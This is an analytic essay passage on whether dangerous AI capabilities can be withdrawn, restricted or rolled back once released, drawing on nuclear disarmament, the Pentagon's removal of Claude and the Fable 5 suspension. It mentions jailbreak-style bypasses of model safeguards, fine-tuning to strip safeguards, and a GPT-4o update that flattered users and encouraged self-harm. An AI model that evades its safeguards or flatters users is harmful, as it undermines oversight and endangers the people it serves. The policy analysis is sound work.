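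The Soviet delay may overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, since the country also had to produce plutonium in an economy devastated by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. An American experiment suggests that tacit knowledge matters less. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but only on paper, and much of the tacit knowledge is needed when people try to build the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Losing the designers would probably end the ability to make advanced and reliable weapons, but much of the danger would remain.

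Ritchie extends the argument from the designers to the whole weapons complex. A country keeps its nuclear weapons only while people fund programmes, modernise factories, write manuals, train recruits and win over politicians. If they stop, the complex breaks down and becomes increasingly hard to rebuild. A government that wants to dismantle it deliberately has to break the links between materials, skills, institutions and the belief that the weapons bring security.

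A similar problem arises in nuclear disarmament, because a state with reactors for civil power or submarines can rearm more easily than a state with neither. The most thorough disarmament would also restrict nuclear power. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees its members the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and nuclear power has support as a replacement for fossil fuels. Governments must choose between keeping the benefits of reactors and making rearmament harder. An AI developer faces the same choice with precursors that support both useful and dangerous capabilities.

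### Where the comparison with AI fails

Like a weapons designer's skill, a model's ability to find flaws in a browser can't be put into words. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as unformulated knowledge that "cannot effectively be stored or transferred" by impersonal means. A neural network's skill can be transferred that way because it is stored in a file, and a stranger's copy works as well as the original. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets something closer to a team of designers than to the description of the bomb that Fuchs gave the Soviet Union.

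A trained model can still be used after the people who trained it retire. Running a large model takes chips and some engineering skill, but far less than training it did.

The comparison with a weapons complex works better for training the next frontier model, which takes data centres, enormous numbers of chips, and engineers who know from experience why a training run is going wrong. If all such work stopped for 30 years, much of that experience would presumably be lost. But while only governments pay for a weapons complex, commercial demand keeps the engineers employed and the chip factories running even if nobody is working on a dangerous capability.

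A country that resumed making bombs after 30 years would find few people who remembered how, but a developer who returned to an abandoned AI capability after three years would probably find it easier to rebuild, because chips would be cheaper and training methods better. *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists the spread of hardware and continued algorithmic progress among the likely causes of that loss.

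To erase public knowledge of how to build these systems, governments would have to stop frontier training in every country that can do it, restrict the chips, and wait for the skills to decay. This is physically possible, but governments would be giving up most of the benefits of future AI to prevent one capability, and a single country that refused could defeat the effort.

### How soon others catch up

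Competitors are already training similar models, so in practice nobody has to reinvent a withheld capability from scratch. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures how long a company can keep a capability from becoming widely available.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 29 May 2026 analysis by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, which found that the most capable open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's general capability index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

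Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed models, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag seems to be longer in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

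The true lag may be longer than most of these figures, which come largely from public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's figure would give eight months. One possible reason for the difference is that some developers tune their models for tests they can see. The post also warns that private tests could overstate the gap, because people who run them on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

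An average is also a poor guide to a model that was unusually far ahead, as Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. The estimates measure differences in test scores, so an open-weight model could match a closed one overall and still lack the particular skill that worried the closed model's developer. Still, they suggest that a company acting alone can delay a capability by months but probably not years. That may be long enough for software companies to fix the flaws a withheld model has found, but it is probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

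These months are not directly comparable with the four years the Soviet copy took. The companies catching up in AI already have experienced staff and large data centres, so they start from a stronger position than the Soviet physicists did. If every leading developer stopped, the lag would no longer be a good estimate of how long the capability would be unavailable.

### Dependence of users and institutions

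The owner of a hosted model can switch it off in an afternoon, but opposition from users can make the removal hard to sustain. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models users could choose in ChatGPT. Users protested immediately. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described a personal attachment to it. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

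OpenAI was replacing a product, so it had little reason to resist its customers. It could have kept GPT-4o switched off if it had been responding to a grave danger. It did retire the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, a share that was so low partly because free users no longer had the choice. Users' dependence on the model had delayed its withdrawal by about six months.

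Institutions have more to rebuild than individuals do. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products* explains that on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase out existing deployments. In early March, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A memo dated 6 March, made public in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. It allowed exemptions only for critical activities with no viable alternative.

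At the time, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems. American forces were using Claude in a war with Iran that had begun the day after Trump's order. The department's chief AI officer said in mid-March that even starting to replace Claude in those operations would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

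Much of the work of replacing the model involved what people had built around it. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows that its builders had made with Anthropic's programming tool. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times, found that some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Developers would lose the automated agents they had built if the model was removed, and some officials were stalling because they expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

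The department moved faster than that. In September, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and more than five weeks past the original deadline, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

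It is less certain that the removal was complete. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report, also cites several people who said the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Some of its sources described use through Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account unless they meant an earlier period. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying the change had no operational impact, but Palantir is a supplier with an obvious interest in reassuring its customer. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said in November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain, which leaves room for other uses.

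If the official account is roughly right, a government removed a deeply embedded model during a war in a little over seven months. Dependence made withdrawal slow and expensive but did not prevent it. Many of the officials thought the order was pointless, and people who believed the model was dangerous might have moved faster.

In another respect, the case was unusually easy, because OpenAI, Google and xAI were all ready to sell the department models that did similar work. The department changed suppliers and kept the capability. An order to give up every model with that capability would have sent analysts back to methods that predate such models. The exemption for activities with no viable alternative would then have covered a great many of them.

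Dependence can also protect open-weight models, even from a government that only wants to restrict their use. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers probably prefer cheap models more than most businesses do, so the national figure is likely lower. But when the White House hinted in late July that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models, the industry objected within days, and 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models.

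### Systems built on the old one

Withdrawing a model does not remove the models that people have made from it. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models as the product of many stages of modification and redistribution, often across several countries. People have fine-tuned thousands of versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards. To remove a dangerous capability from every derived model, an authority would have to find each one and test whether it has the capability. A lightly fine-tuned copy probably does, but a much smaller model trained on the original's outputs may not. No complete record of derived models exists, so for open-weight models this task is as hopeless as deleting every copy of the original.

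A company may distil a hosted model into cheaper products or use its outputs to train a successor, and either step can pass on a capability that the company discovers only later. If it has kept good records, it can identify the affected models and retrain them from an earlier point. The obstacle is then the cost, which could approach that of a new pretraining run.

Outsiders can also train on a hosted model's answers. @IT reports that the White House accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. A company cannot change the models its competitors trained this way. It has some control beforehand, because a capability it has reliably blocked from the start is less likely to spread through distillation than one it has offered to the public for a year.

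Software that a model wrote also stays in use after the model is switched off. Most of this code is harmless, and replacing it is ordinary engineering work, as with Maven's workflows. But if the model has already written a working exploit for someone, that person still has the exploit after the shutdown.

### Acting before the harms are known

All these obstacles tend to grow while a system is in use, which suggests acting early. David Collingridge explained why that is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to control, people don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Other technologies and habits have adjusted to the new one by then, so changing it means changing them too, as in the small example of Maven.

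AI developers know somewhat more at the outset than this dilemma assumes. They test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and researchers were writing test questions about bioweapons before any model could help much with making one. But models also develop capabilities that nobody intended, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview did with hacking. *The Closing Window* warns that it may be difficult or impossible to recognise the point after which governments can no longer restrain AI, so it recommends caution.

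How long an AI model stays easy to control depends on how it is released. A hosted model gradually becomes harder to control as people come to rely on it, but the developer can watch how they use it in the meantime. An open-weight model stops being easy to control at the first download, possibly before anyone outside the company has tested it thoroughly. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. A developer who followed this advice would host a powerful model for a while before publishing the weights, since it can publish them later but cannot take them back.

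## Governance that relies on rollback

Hosting a model before publishing its weights only helps if the company can withdraw the model when something goes wrong. Much of AI governance assumes that it can, but the seventh premise is that governance cannot rely on rollback. Companies can clearly switch off a hosted model, and in June 2026 one of the most capable models in the world went offline for almost three weeks. It is much less clear that they can return users to a system that lacks one dangerous capability and still does everything else.

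### Five kinds of rollback

People use "rollback" for at least five different actions, and these differ in what they do to the capability.

| Action | What the company does | What happens to the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting a feature | Filters outputs, blocks a subject, limits the use of tools | Stays in the model, harder to reach |
| Restricting users | Bars some accounts, or admits only approved ones | Stays available to everyone still admitted |
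| Restoring an earlier version | Serves an older model instead | Leaves the service only if the older model lacks it |
| Withdrawing a model | Stops offering it to anyone | Stays in the stored weights |
| Destroying a model | Deletes the weights | Goes, along with everything else, until someone trains another model |

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for using such measures, adapted from how computer security teams respond to intrusions. A company decides in advance what evidence will trigger a restriction, who may order it and what customers will use in the meantime. It then monitors the deployed model, applies the restriction when that evidence appears, and restores service once it has dealt with the problem. Some restrictions should take effect automatically, because a filter that needs a manager's approval first will let the dangerous answer through.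 For others, the plan suggests giving several people the authority to act, as Toyota did when it let any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord.

The plan lists "removal of dangerous capabilities" as one of many tools, along with output filters and limits on how much text a model can process at once. The suggested methods are fine-tuning, training on human feedback and concept erasure, a form of unlearning. According to a footnote, training on human feedback only steers a model away from dangerous outputs. The paper dates from September 2023, before most of the experiments in which attackers restored supposedly removed knowledge.

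Removal matters more to the plan than its place in the list suggests. In one example, a company finds that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It keeps the model running for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the exploit, selectively removed the capability, or both. If it can do neither, it must either leave the customers it moved on the old model indefinitely or accept a filter as good enough.

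### What rollback needs

A rollback can remove a danger and keep the service running only if four conditions hold. Someone must notice the danger in time. An earlier version of the model without the danger must exist. The people and systems that depend on the model must be able to use that earlier version. Finally, whoever orders the rollback must control every copy of the dangerous version.

Tests before release can miss dangers, and new dangers can develop afterwards. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out that people find ways to get more out of a deployed model, for example by connecting it to tools or writing better prompts. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts a user may send each hour, without changing the model it tested. A type of agent software that used to stall after a few minutes becomes practical, and a political group uses it to destabilise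 a small country's government.

Such cases also undermine the second condition. If new software brought out the capability, the previous model may show it too when connected to the same software. The plan therefore allows a company to withdraw several earlier versions along with the current one when it doesn't know whether reverting would help.

The plan recommends arranging a fallback in advance for those who depend on the model and writing it into contracts. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Early on, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Both withdrawals were easy because almost nobody had built anything on the models. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as customers came to rely on them. A company that withdraws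 its model when others don't may also lose those customers to a less cautious competitor.

The plan excludes open-weight models because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" on them. Someone else's uncontrolled model can also force a company to withdraw its own. In another scenario, people use a leaked model to invent prompts that get past the filters on a better, hosted model. The hosted model's owner can't fix the filters fast enough and takes the model offline.

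Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested rollback under unusually favourable conditions. They built a simulated robot whose skills are separately installed modules with version numbers, so an earlier version is always available. Rollback still succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases in which a new module's behaviour drifted after activation. Screening new modules before activation worked better. It prevented unsafe activations in all six rounds of upgrades, whereas 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round without it. Screening also lowered task success from 72.9% to 67.4%. A language model's abilities don't come in modules with version numbers unless the developer has trained it that way, so returning to an earlier version of the model changes everything at once.

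### A capability found two versions late

Suppose a company releases a new version of its model every six months, starting with version 1 in month 0. Version 3, released in month 12, is the first that can give serious help with a dangerous pathogen. The company discovers this in month 26, two months after releasing version 5. By then, people have had access to the capability for 14 months. Restoring version 4 would not remove the capability, because version 4 has it too. The most recent version without it is version 2, which is 20 months old.

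If the company hosts the model, it can block the subject in version 5 the same day and give only verified laboratories access to the unblocked model. Before restoring version 2, it has to test that model with whatever method exposed the capability in version 5. It also has to consider its customers. Suppose 1,000 businesses have built products on the service, and 700 of these products would still work on version 4 but only 200 on version 2. Restoring version 2 would in effect withdraw the service from the other 800 businesses. If the company had found the capability in month 13, it would have had to go back only one version, and hardly anyone would have built on version 3. After 14 months, it will be strongly tempted to rely on the block alone and describe it as a rollback.

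If the company published the weights, it can delete versions 3, 4 and 5 from its website and ask others to delete their copies. Many honest users could perhaps go back to version 2, but an attacker who has version 3 has no reason to switch. Finding the capability in month 13 would have helped only if nobody had downloaded the model in the first month.

Later testing is therefore much less useful for an open-weight model. Suppose the tests before each release have a 60% chance of finding the capability. If misses are independent, the chance of missing it is 0.4 in version 3, 0.4² = 0.16 in both versions 3 and 4, and 0.4³ = 0.064 in all three versions. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because similar tests tend to miss similar things. A host can act on later findings, so the chance that the capability is still in service unnoticed falls from 40% to about 6%. For open weights, the chance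 that the capability is in circulation stays at 40%, since only the tests before version 3 could have prevented it.

A ban is one partial measure that remains. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that an American ban could reach the platforms that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them. It would drive a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies. According to the article, the real enforcement problem is offshore, where American law does not reach. Law-abiding users would also give up the model first, so benign uses would shrink faster than the danger.

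### What the law can order

The European Union's AI Act already provides for some of these actions. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, which reproduces the text in force, says the Commission may make requests of a provider where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may request measures to comply with the provider's general duties, or measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. It may also ask the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

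A provider that fails to comply with a request from the Commission can be fined under Article 101. Under a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, withdrawal and recall are means of enforcing the Act. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

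Restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to the model as a whole. The clause on reducing risks could cover the removal of a single capability, but it doesn't specify the measures or how hard they should be to undo. A provider would probably offer a filter, since it can deliver that soonest, and a binding promise to run it could end the case with the capability still in the weights. That may be reasonable for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the Commission can stop the provider from distributing it further, but a recall would not reach existing copies.

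American regulators have gone further and ordered companies to destroy models, though for a different reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo storage company Everalbum of keeping the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts and of turning on face recognition by default for most users of its app, Ever. The 2021 settlement, *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave Everalbum 90 days to delete or destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, and required the company to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

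A year later, the FTC used the same formula against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc* reports that the companies marketed a weight management service to children as young as eight and illegally collected their health information. They paid a $1.5 million penalty. The order, as quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), gave them 90 days to destroy every model or algorithm they had developed even partly with the children's data. A court approved the order on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC.

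These orders remove whole products. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains the reasoning, which the FTC had already applied to the political data firm Cambridge Analytica in 2019. A trained algorithm is the product of its data, so a company that keeps the algorithm keeps the benefit of data it had no right to. The words "in part" make the rule very broad. If a company trained a model on a billion photographs and had collected a thousand of them unlawfully, it would have to delete the model, including everything the model had learned from the rest.

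However, the orders don't take the capability away from the company. Everalbum could train a new face recognition model on pictures from users who consented, and the order sets out how to obtain that consent. Destroying the model and starting again without the forbidden data is the most expensive way to meet the data-deletion standard from privacy law. This remedy is suitable when the problem is where the data came from. A regulator worried about what a model can do would also have to forbid the company from training another model with the same ability, even on lawful data, and neither order did that.

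### Rollback in practice

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 met all four conditions. Casper and colleagues report that, after the release, outside evaluation identified the model's flattery and its encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI still had the previous version, which people had been using shortly before, and had not published the weights. But the fault was a tendency rather than a capability. The earlier model could also flatter a user who asked for it, and the update made the model do so unprompted. Restoring an earlier version works well against a fault that came with the last update, but when a capability builds up over several generations, from the same training that makes the model useful, there is no recent and harmless version to restore.

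The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is more relevant to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 along with Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart. Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the US Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed.

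The government had ordered a restriction on users, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for establishing their users' nationality. Without such controls, a company can comply with an order like this only by withdrawing the model.

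The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could use such a bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the report showed anything special. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, taking Fable 5 offline did not prevent anyone from doing what the report described.

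The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing for joint research. Mythos 5, the configuration with fewer safeguards, had begun to return earlier, on 26 June, to a smaller group. The government approved access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, by Bove's count. The two sides had negotiated who could access the capability and how, and Anthropic describes no change to the model itself.

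Conditions for a rollback were nearly ideal. Outsiders found the bypass within days of release, customers had barely begun to rely on the model, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company held the weights. The episode still ended with the same model behind a stronger filter. Nor does hosting a model itself guarantee a company complete control over it. Interconnects notes that outsiders gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos even during its most limited private test.

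OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 avoided most of these difficulties. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company dropped the planned public release after internal safety tests. Because OpenAI found the problem before release, it had no public deployment to roll back, no public users who depended on the model, and no published copies to recall. Shelving a model still leaves its weights with the company, so any risk from theft or internal use remains.

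The seventh premise is thus too broad for hosted models. A government can count on being able to restrict or withdraw one if it is willing to accept the work involved, which in the Pentagon's case was seven months. It has no comparable reason to expect the same model to return without the capability. For open-weight models the premise is almost entirely correct, and a rule that permits publication on the assumption that a regulator can order a recall later offers very little protection.

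### Deciding before release

If rollback is unreliable, the important decisions have to come earlier. Before training, a developer can leave hazardous material out or confine it to a removable module, if it knows what to look for. Governments can also act early. *The Closing Window*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, recommends policies that would let governments restrain AI development later while imposing a relatively small burden today. It lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the events that could take this option away. The reasoning is persuasive for light measures, such as keeping records of who owns large numbers of AI chips. It is much less persuasive for halting development, because a halt would sacrifice the benefits that the option is supposed to protect.

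Another possibility is to require proof, before the weights are released, that the dangerous capability is gone. In a July 2026 opinion piece, Judd Rosenblatt, who heads the company AE Studio and the AI Alignment Foundation, proposed that the United States build the world's most capable open-weight model and strip out the dangerous capabilities before release. He points to experiments with GRAM, the removable-module method, in which the model behaved as though it had never learned the removed material. His standard is that the capability should stay absent when people attack the model.

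That standard could be relative or absolute. A relative test would pass the model if restoring the capability takes as much effort as teaching it from scratch. An absolute test would fix a budget, say $10,000 of computing and all the texts in public libraries, and pass the model only if an attacker with that budget can't reach the dangerous level. A government needs the absolute test to judge whether publication is safe. A model trained on filtered data passes the relative test by construction, but it may well fail the absolute one, since researchers have estimated that retraining such a model in hazardous biology costs under $100.

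GRAM has not passed a test of that kind, because the published attack on it was far too small. Success with small research models also may not carry over to commercial ones. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of data filtering proved ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that companies often don't publish the details needed for precise comparisons, such as how much data they filtered.

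Rosenblatt's list of removable subjects also raises the question of who would draw it up. The list includes biological weapons, offensive cyber and nuclear capabilities, but also antisemitism, which is more a matter of attitudes and history than of ability. A model that knew nothing about antisemitism could not help a moderator recognise it. Offensive cyber capabilities overlap so much with programming that the most capable open-weight model would probably have many of them whatever its developers deleted. A requirement to prove removability would be most useful for narrow biological subjects where the missing texts are hard to get. For offensive cyber capabilities, it would in practice ban publishing the best coding models, and a legislature that wants such a ban should debate it openly.

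Tiered access, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, keeps the capability available to a gene therapy laboratory or a security team, but legitimate users outside the approved group lose access. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that guardrails on closed models can make it impossible to use them to find and patch holes in other people's systems. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, and could draw money and attention away from repairing the weak systems that make AI-assisted attacks so dangerous.

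Clearer rules for when to act would address part of this criticism. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. It has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. A government that had agreed to such a scale beforehand might have asked for a new classifier without forcing the model offline. But the scale would apply to the companies writing it, so governments and outside researchers should help set the thresholds.

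Withholding the weights keeps all five kinds of rollback possible, but it also gives up the most benefits. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that 235 companies signed, cites open-source software, which began as a challenge to tight corporate control and now supports most of the internet. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, names Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation among the signatories, with OpenAI joining later. He reads the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions on open models, which were a reasonable worry after what happened to Fable 5. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that cheap open models make more valuable. That interest doesn't refute their argument, and Casper and colleagues, who take the risks of open weights seriously, say that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research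 on a model close to the frontier.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that each developer currently decides for itself whether to publish model weights, with no shared standards. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. Neither a rule against publication nor a recall order would affect such a model.

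### The case against acting early

All of these alternatives require a decision before anyone has seen the harm, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Poor evidence can lead a government to restrict a harmless model as easily as it can lead a developer to publish a dangerous one. In the suspension of Fable 5, for example, the government acted on what Anthropic says was verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

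One of the two mistakes is easier to correct than the other. Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back after 19 days. A developer who holds back weights for six months and finds nothing wrong can publish them then. The loss in each case is real but limited and temporary.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *B* be the benefit lost by hosting a model for six months before publishing the weights. Let *q* be the chance that the model has a grave capability nobody has found, *d* the chance that six months of use and testing would reveal it, and *H* the harm that publication would cause if it did have the capability. Waiting is worthwhile if

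*q* · *d* · *H* > *B*.

If *q* is 2% and *d* is 50%, the harm has to be more than 100 times the benefit lost. The harm from a pandemic could easily exceed that, but the harm from a somewhat better tool for writing fraudulent emails would not. Critics of early action can fairly reply that nobody knows *q*, and that anyone who imagines a large enough *H* can justify waiting forever. *H* should also include only the harm this release would add. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by months, so if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, holding this one back prevents little harm.

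The developer has more influence over *d* than over the other variables. It could raise *d* well above 50% by giving outside researchers six months to try to elicit dangerous capabilities, fine-tune the model under supervision and attack its safeguards. If the developer just leaves the model on its servers and waits for complaints, users lose the same benefit *B*, and the developer may learn little.
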